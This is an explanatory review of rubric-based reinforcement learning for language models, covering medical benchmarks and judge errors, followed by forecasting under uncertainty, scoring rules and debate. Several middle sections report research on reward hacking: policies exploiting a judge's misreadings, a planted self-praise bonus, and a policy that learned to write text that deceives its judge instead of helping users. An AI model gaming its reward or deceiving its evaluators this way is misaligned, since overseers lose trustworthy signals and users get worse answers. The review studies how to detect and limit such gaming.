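| Asks whether the patient has missed any tablets | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests eating less salt | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Pitfall: tells the patient to double a drug without asking a doctor | 0.9 | Avoided | Avoided |
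| Reward | | 1.9/3.6 = 0.53 | 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 |

The long answer gets the higher reward even though it omits what the patient most needs to hear. If it also told the patient to double the dose of a drug, its reward would fall to 1.7/3.6 = 0.47.

CLR-voyance's formula subtracts points for mistakes, so the long answer with the mistake would score (1.7 − 0.9)/2.7 = 0.30. After GRPO's rescaling, both formulas give the same advantages unless an answer's total is negative.

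### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer to each question. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one design, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program added up the weights of the criteria the answer met. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

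The test for the medical models was HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Models trained with the best rubric design scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. On a multiple-choice science test, which needs no rubric to mark, the advantage was 7%.

HealthBench can also be used for training. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

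| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Writing the rubrics without a reference answer lowered the score by 3.9 points, about a third of the rubrics' advantage over the judge's rating alone. Much of the expertise in the model-written rubrics therefore seems to come from the reference answers. In a separate comparison, the score was 37.2% whether or not the rubrics included pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write because it has to anticipate the policy's mistakes.

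GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so if the policy had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, its test score would have risen too.

### When the judge misreads a criterion

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two errors separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%.

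Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

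By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things that the panel could not find in the answers. The judge's errors followed patterns that a policy could learn, unlike random errors. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training stopped.

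The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a statement that was on the right topic but not specific enough. For example, a judge might accept "see a doctor if you are worried" as telling the patient to get help today. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

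Some judge models seem to pay too little attention to the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that judge models often kept the same verdict after the researchers reversed the criterion or the answer. A simple classifier that saw only the rubric could partly predict the verdicts. Numerical scores can also be quite inaccurate. RAND, a research organisation, reports average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for its automated rubric graders.

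In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a weakness in a judge to study how a policy finds it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench and added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

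Other bonuses rewarded particular words, blessings and a particular layout. The policy exploited a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, it took 68 and 91 steps when the feature was about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and 460 steps when the feature was clearly rarer in good answers. It never learned to exploit the layout bonus. Harmless-looking features that often appear in good answers may therefore be the most important to monitor.

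### When the rubric omits what matters

Using a stronger judge helped much less with qualities the rubric left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the policy trained with the stronger judge to answers from the untrained model. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't.

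The ratings made without the rubric suggest why. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. Training with the stronger judge instead of the weaker one roughly halved the loss in overall quality.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether statements were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. A rubric writer can fairly easily list what a reply about heart failure should mention, but would find it much harder to list every way the reply could mislead the patient or overwhelm them with detail. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy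 met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once. But HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, so a higher HealthBench score may also partly reflect longer answers.

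### Why adding up points can mislead

HealthBench includes a separate set of "consensus criteria" that physicians agreed on. These criteria measure whether the reply gets the main decision right for the patient, for instance by clearly stating an emergency referral. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept them out of training and compared "coverage", the score on the criteria written for each conversation, with "appropriateness", the score on the consensus criteria.

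Rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI model assigned these scores, but two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers, one in 65.7% of comparisons and the other in 93.6%. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

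The paper attributes the problem more to adding up points than to the criteria themselves. With a sum, a policy can make up for a missed decision with easy extras, as in the long answer to the 74-year-old. This incentive was visible before any training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a simple paraphrase changed it.

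ProRubric, the paper's remedy, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. For the 74-year-old, one group could contain the advice to get help today and the pitfall, and another could contain the remaining three criteria. The short answer would still score 1.9/3.6 = 0.53, but the long one would now score only 1.7/3.6 = 0.47, so the better answer would score higher. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

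| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the loss of appropriateness. A single rating for the whole rubric did as well as ProRubric in medicine, without grouping the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that a single rating worked best. But both methods recovered less than two-fifths of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so extra material is still rewarded, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

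The results also varied by subject. In science, changing how the original criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the wording of the criteria matters there too. In creative and other writing tasks, ordinary rubric training raised appropriateness by 16 points. The explanations from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and from Mahmoud and colleagues are therefore compatible. Adding up the scores makes it easy for an answer to compensate for a missed criterion by meeting others, and no way of combining criteria can penalise a fault that none of them covers.

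Supervised fine-tuning on example answers supplied with the rubrics did better than any of these rewards, with an appropriateness of 66.3 and similar coverage, but it lowered the model's score on medical examination questions by 5.7 points. Where good example answers exist, training on them directly is at least worth trying.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate them, then used those judges to train policies on general requests.

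When the small judges gave scores without reasoning, the policies soon earned nearly full marks from them, while the policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Rubrics didn't prevent it either, although they raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

Policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the best-scoring policy had learned to write text that deceived the judge and did not help the user. The same policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on another benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1. Changing GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to guard against this deception did not stop it.

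One of the reasoning judges had an agreement score of 89.3, almost the same as that of the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, yet the policies trained with the two judges behaved very differently. Agreement on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor predictor of how a judge would perform in training. GPT-OSS-120B was also the stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where it was much harder to exploit than GPT-4o-mini. A second judge model is a useful check, but people still need to read some of the answers.

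### Changing the criteria and stopping in time

A policy can settle on a shortcut more easily if meeting the same criteria earns it the same reward at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those answers' scores with each other. Every 20 steps, they checked progress with a stronger judge that cost twenty times as much as the training judge.

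| Stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model | Peak | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard HealthBench questions, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Hard HealthBench questions, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Research questions, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Research questions, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria made the decline smaller but barely changed the peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with half the criteria dropped. Repeated criteria weaken the method, because if a requirement appears twice and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues improved the results further by dropping similar criteria together.

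The training reward keeps rising past the peak, so stopping there requires another way to recognise it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no second judge. The policy generates answers with the rubric in its input, and a program measures how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

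Ye and Benton (2026) train against a judge model until the policy starts to over-optimise, then stop to collect new expert feedback on a small number of answers, update the judge and continue training. The experts' feedback therefore covers the kinds of answer the policy has recently learned to write, where it is most needed.

### Judges that prefer AI writing

Judge models often choose AI writing over an expert's, which is a problem when the task is to write well. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Meta, 2026) tested this by having AI models write replacements for sections of published papers. Judge models preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. The main test kept the two versions to a similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the preference. *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the AI sections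 won every time when the judge used a rubric written by GPT-5.6.

Meta's method revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections score higher than the models'. On only five held-out papers, the models' sections scored an average of 4.2 points higher at first, but after seven rounds the experts' sections scored 2.76 points higher. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model against the new rubrics. On a scale where the human originals score 10, it reached 9.60 for paper sections but only 4.0 for Wikipedia articles, up from 2.7. GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 for Wikipedia articles without this training.

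The evidence from human readers is 38 blind judgements. Researchers preferred the trained model's versions of sections from their own papers to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and readers preferred its stories by 19 to 1. These comparisons show that training improved the model's writing, but not that the trained model writes as well as an expert. The method also assumes that the expert's version is the better one. If it isn't, the model will learn the expert's weaknesses, and if the rubrics reward superficial signs of human authorship, it will learn those.

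### What a rubric verifies

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the known correct one. Rubrics can also supplement such a check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions whose final answers are right.

Without a known answer, a rubric can only show whether a response meets the criteria someone wrote. Criteria written from a patient's later record have some connection to what happened, but most criteria record what an expert or a model thought a good answer would contain. For a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, one rubric from Gunjal and colleagues requires the answer to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, because the reference answer does. The standard formula gives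 a total of 780 units. A physician who chose to replace half of that first, or 390 units, would lose the points even if that dose was better for the patient.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. In the 1980s, most physicians thought that beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, were dangerous for patients with heart failure. A rubric from that time would have listed prescribing one as a pitfall. In 1999, two large randomised trials found that beta blockers cut deaths by about a third in patients whose hearts, like the 74-year-old's, pumped too weakly. A policy trained on the older rubric would have learned to withhold them, even if the judge never misread a criterion.

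## Where measurable risk gives way to uncertainty

Trials could expose the mistake about beta blockers because there were thousands of similar patients to compare. Many judgements have no such group of similar cases, and some have no fact that could make them right or wrong. Without outcomes to check against, a developer has to reward something else, and what the system learns from that reward depends on why the outcomes are missing.

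### Three kinds of chance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) called measurable chance "risk" and unmeasurable chance "uncertainty". His argument starts from three cases. Arithmetic gives the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die, so there is no need to throw it thousands of times to find out. An insurer can't calculate the chance that a building will burn down this way, but can measure it by counting fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because there are no sufficiently similar decisions to count. The manufacturer has to make an estimate and then estimate how far to trust it.

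Measured risk causes a business little trouble. A champagne producer can't tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the producer can treat the loss as an ordinary cost.

According to Knight, measured chances and estimates differ in degree. Nothing is completely unique, so anyone can create a class of like cases, such as "all factory extensions", by accepting looser similarities. One can also group a person's judgements on many different matters and see how often that person is right. Businesses choose and pay managers partly on this basis. A developer does much the same when testing a forecasting model on a thousand unrelated questions.

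In *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, John Maynard Keynes described probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. In his view, evidence can support a conclusion without supporting any particular number. He also considered the "weight" of evidence, meaning how much of it there is. Five heads in ten tosses and 500 heads in 1,000 both suggest a chance of 50%, but the longer series has more weight. In 1937 he gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of something whose probability cannot be calculated.

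### Savage's reply and Ellsberg's urn

The statistician Leonard Savage disagreed. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proved that anyone whose choices between bets satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a probability for every event, however unusual. If you would rather bet that the price of copper will rise than that a fair coin will land heads, you are treating the rise as more than 50% likely.

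People with inconsistent probabilities can also lose money. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) reviews a related argument by Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if an event happens, and 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs 1.30 and always returns 1, a loss of 0.30.

Daniel Ellsberg produced a famous counterexample in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather win a prize on red than on black, which implies:

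P(red) > P(black)

The same people would rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies:

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red)

No set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to prefer bets with known odds, and some stand by their choices even after someone explains the contradiction. Savage's defenders call this a mistake.

A developer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because a consistent agent's probabilities can be inaccurate even if Savage was right that it always has them. A single probability also leaves out how much is known about the odds. For Ellsberg's urn, a model could reasonably give 1/3 for both red and black, but its user couldn't tell from this that the number of red balls is known and the number of black ones isn't.

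### How far ahead forecasting skill reaches

People can forecast some one-off political events with measurable skill, even though such events look like clear cases of Knight's uncertainty. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. A typical question, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

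*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, two years in a row, the previous year's top forecasters did not slip back towards the average. They should have done so if their best scores had been luck. The organisers had put them into elite teams, so teamwork may partly explain why they stayed ahead.

Most of these questions looked less than a year ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers or that particular borders would change. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" forecaster gives every country the true average frequency,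 which nobody could have known at the time.

| Subject and horizon | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

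Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. This is evidence of long-range skill, but it depends on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 15 experts. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Expertise didn't improve forecasts about borders, and extrapolating the trend suggests that after about 50 years these forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%.

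Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. There was no war, so the experts scored better, but if there had been one they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. The absence of a war also doesn't show that the risk was small. If the risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of going 25 years without a war (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). For the next hundred years the two groups gave nearly the same answer, 40% and 42%, so even a reliable ranking of the forecasters wouldn't narrow down the risk.

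### One drug, four questions

Suppose a company has developed a new heart failure drug that the 74-year-old might one day take. Four questions about the drug show where there are no longer outcomes to check a judgement against.

| Question | What would settle it | Training signal that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Will its trial succeed this year? | The published result | The outcome, scored with the Brier reward |
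| Will it be standard care in ten years? | Treatment guidelines in ten years' time | Old drugs whose fate is known, and nearer events such as approval |
| Would another research programme have done more good? | Nothing anyone can observe | Parts of the alternative that someone later tries, and experts' opinions |
| Is its price fair? | No fact | The costs and benefits behind the price, and people's opinions |

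The drug trial is close to Knight's example of a building that might burn down, where the risk can be estimated from similar cases. Many drugs have reached the same stage, the company has to say in advance what counts as success, and the result is known within months.

The ten-year question also has an answer, but it may be hard to establish. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that vague wording often makes old long-range forecasts impossible to judge, and that agencies may stop collecting the necessary data. "Standard care" would need a definition that still makes sense in ten years. Training on questions about older drugs avoids the wait, although a language model's earlier training data may already include which of them succeeded.

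It is also unclear which older drugs to count. Suppose 30 of 100 earlier heart drugs became standard care, including 5 of the 8 that work in the same way as the new one. The larger group gives an estimate of 30%, with a standard error of about 5 points, and the smaller group gives 63%, with a standard error of about 17 points. The larger group may be too different from the new drug, and the smaller one is too small to give a precise estimate. Knight noted that perfectly alike cases would all end the same way, so they would not solve the problem either. Risk starts to give way to uncertainty here because the estimate depends more on which cases someone decides to count than on their outcomes.

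We can't observe what an unfunded research programme would have achieved, just as we can't observe how a patient would have responded to a treatment they didn't have. Funders who award some grants by lottery can measure what funding achieves on average, but not what a particular unfunded programme would have achieved. Judging which programme would do more good also requires deciding how to compare, say, a longer life for a few patients with an easier one for many.

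Whether a drug's price is fair is a value judgement. A model can still learn to estimate how many hospital stays the drug prevents and what it costs to make, or to predict what patients, insurers or a government agency would call fair.

### Why no single score rewards an honest range

A sensible answer to the ten-year question might be "somewhere between 30% and 63%". Statisticians call such a range an imprecise probability. To train a model to give honest ranges, a developer would want a proper scoring rule for them. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous, single-number score can reward honesty about both ranges and ordinary probabilities.

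The table shows how three natural attempts fail. The numbers are penalties, so lower is better, and each is the same whether or not the event happens.

| How to score a report | 0–100% | 25–75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty for whichever end is closer to the outcome | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus the width of the range | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Brier penalties for both ends, plus 1 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.50 |

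If a range forecast is scored only by the end closer to the outcome, no forecast can beat "anything from 0 to 100%". Under the other two rules, a forecaster whose honest range is 25–75% always scores better by saying 50%.

More sophisticated formulas have the same problem. Every report has two penalties, one that applies if the event happens and one if it doesn't. As a single-number forecast rises from 0 to 100%, its two penalties trace a continuous curve. If the penalties for a range lie on or above that curve, some single number has penalties no higher whatever happens, so the forecaster has no reason to report the range. If they lie below the curve, the range has lower penalties than some single number whatever happens, so a forecaster who believes that number should report the range instead.

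*Scoring imprecise credences*, by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, uses a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that philosophers can't both judge beliefs purely by accuracy and accept ranges of probabilities as rational beliefs. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, by Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), similarly proves that the only scores that never discourage an honest range are those that treat every report alike.

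Getting around the theorem requires more than a single fixed score. Seidenfeld and colleagues score the lower end of the range first and use the upper end only to break ties. A forecaster who prepares for the worst case within its range then does best by reporting honestly.

In Singh and colleagues' method, the person who will use the forecast chooses at random how much weight to give each end of a probability range. For example, a hospital might receive the range 30–63% and put a quarter of the weight on the lower end, which gives a combined probability of about 55%. The hospital then orders the amount of the drug that would be best at 55%, and the forecaster receives a share of the benefit. Because the forecaster doesn't know the weights in advance, distorting either end could lead to a worse order.

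Both methods elicit a range the forecaster already has, which makes them hard to use for training. GRPO raises the average reward over the training cases, and the average score for either end of the range is best when that end equals the share of those cases in which the event happened. Training would therefore push both ends to the same number. Switching to another proper scoring rule wouldn't help. Several improved a model's forecasts on 965 questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), but each is designed for a single probability.

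Rewarding a model for abstaining doesn't train it to distinguish measurable risk from uncertainty either, because it may decline to predict a fair coin toss, whose odds are known exactly, as well as an event whose odds nobody knows.

A developer can instead build the range outside the reward. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) creates several versions of one base model by adding a different small set of trained parameters for each. Their probabilities form the range, and the system commits to an answer only if no probability within the range would favour another. If three versions gave the drug 30%, 45% and 63%, the system would not commit. However, versions of one model can all be wrong in the same way, which would make the range too narrow.

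A developer can also train the model to describe the evidence. A program can check how many similar drugs there have been and how many became standard care. The user learns far more from "five of the eight most similar drugs became standard care, but only 30 of 100 heart drugs overall did" than from "47%".

### What the substitutes reward when everyone is wrong

When outcomes are missing, a developer can reward success on questions that resolve sooner, consistency, or agreement with other people or with the model itself. A hypothetical model trained in 1985, when most physicians were still wrong about beta blockers, illustrates what each method rewards when a mistake is widely shared.

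| What earns the reward | Effect on the right answer, that beta blockers help |
|---|---|
| Predicting nearer events | Punished at first, because patients can feel worse in the early weeks |
| Probabilities that fit together | None, because right and wrong answers can be equally consistent |
| Peer prediction: a report that predicts a colleague's report | Punished |
| Bayesian truth serum: an answer more common than people expected | Rewarded only if more physicians privately agree than their colleagues expect |
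| Reciprocal scoring: predicting another group's typical forecast | Punished |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | Punished unless the model already usually gives it |

Of the substitutes here, only shorter-term questions are still settled by events. For the new drug, they could include whether regulators approve it within two years and whether a guideline mentions it within four. Answering them correctly is evidence, but not proof, of skill at the ten-year question. Tetlock and colleagues found that the forecasters who did better early on also lost accuracy more slowly, but their comparison covered only two topics.

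Making forecasts consistent can improve them before the outcome is known. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 70%. Changing these to 45% and 55% lowers the total Brier penalty by 0.045 whether or not the event happens. Forecasts over different periods should also be consistent. A steady risk of 1% a year implies a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% over a century, so a model that gives 1% for both has made a mistake. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores. But this correlation was among models that had not been trained only for consistency. A model trained that way could give every drug a 0% chance of success and a 100% chance of failure, and still get a perfect consistency score.

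Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores a person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. For example, two cardiologists might privately review a drug that has an even chance of being good. Each finds a good drug promising 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If one cardiologist finds the drug promising, there is a 66% chance that the other does too. If not, the chance is 41%. The scorer converts each report into the matching probability and compares it with the colleague's report using the Brier score, which penalises squared error. Neither cardiologist can expect to gain by lying if the other is honest. But each receives an average penalty of about 0.23 when both are honest and only 0.11 when both always say "promising". An AI system trained on this reward could learn the same strategy.

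In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), people also predict how others will answer. Each answer scores the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, and people get separate points for accurate predictions. If 40% of people call the drug's price fair but the average prediction was 25%, that answer scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. This encourages people to give their honest opinion even if they think it is unpopular, so the method suits the question about price, but it can't show that the opinion is right.

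Reciprocal scoring is designed for questions that nobody can ever resolve. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had skilled forecasters predict the median forecast of another skilled group, on the theory that the easiest way to do this is to work out the truth. That may be so when people's errors are independent. But a forecaster in 1985 who gave beta blockers an 80% chance of helping, when the other group's median was 5%, would have received a penalty of 0.75² ≈ 0.56, and none for answering 5%.

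Shared errors are an even bigger concern with AI systems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, nine leading judge models together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

### When a model votes on its own answers

A majority-vote reward needs no outside information. The policy generates a group of answers, the most common answer becomes the label, and each answer that matches it receives a reward.

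Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer works better at first than one might expect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose all sixteen answers to a question are wrong, three of them say 12, and no other answer appears more than twice. Those three wrongly earn a reward, but the other thirteen correctly earn nothing. On a small set of problems, this kind of training raised a model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 12.9% to 40.2%.

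As the policy becomes more uniform, more of its answers match the majority and fewer rewards are correct. In one longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another study, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. In one large comparison, every reward of this general kind eventually led to collapse, and even the most stable runs lasted only about 1,000 steps.

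Average scores can rise even when a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Across three models, training made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for the model and only 0.7% newly solvable, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

Adding correct labels from an outside source for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Researchers can get such labels in mathematics, but there is no correct label for whether a drug's price is fair. Training on the majority vote would turn a model that outputs "fair" 60% of the time into one that always does, which would hide a reasonable disagreement.

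### Debate and deliberation

Debate at least ensures that the judge hears an argument for the minority answer. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and the winner earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. If debate had been used in 1985, one model would have had to argue for beta blockers, although the judge might still have rejected the argument.

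The experimental evidence on debate is encouraging but limited. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debates and 60% without, while AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained models to win such debates and found that this made the judge more accurate, whereas training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had more mixed results when the debaters knew nothing that the judge didn't. All these experiments used questions with known answers and models that are now old. In a debate about the price of a drug, an opponent could expose a false claim about manufacturing costs, but the verdict would still depend on the judge's values.

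People don't always reach agreement by arguing either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to discuss long-term risks to humanity, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organisers expected the two groups to converge, but they didn't, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. Short-term results haven't shown which group to trust, because the two were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so, even after months of discussion.

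Discussion can still produce better questions. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. The first gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does. The second gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of building a bomb if it does. A reward based on agreement or on the final outcome would be the same for both forecasters. If they explained their reasoning, a developer could score the two estimates separately. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so the first forecaster was badly wrong about its survival and the second about its intentions.

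## Testing whether the trained judgement holds on cases nobody can check

Once a hospital has a model that diagnoses diseases well, somebody will ask it which treatment to choose. If the model was rewarded only for its diagnoses, the quality of its treatment advice depends on how much of its training carries over.

### Do checked and unchecked skills rise together?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an optimistic view of AI's softer skills. It reports that every capability Anthropic can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". It suggests that research taste, which includes knowing which problems matter, might be "just another AI capability that AI systems fail at for a time".

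The philosopher Toby Ord replied that gains on checkable tasks carry over only partly to other tasks, and that unchecked skills may plateau at a lower level. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that an intelligence explosion from AI systems improving themselves is credible but probably won't happen. Anthropic also concedes that more computing power and data might not produce a great researcher's judgement, but considers a stall unlikely.

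The two positions are hard to tell apart because the same scores can fit both. Suppose a checked skill closes half the remaining gap to 100 each year, and an unchecked skill closes half the remaining gap to 60. Starting from zero, the checked skill reaches 50, 75 and 88 after one, two and three years, and the unchecked skill reaches 30, 45 and 53. The two curves have the same shape, as Anthropic says, and the second levels off lower, as Ord expects.

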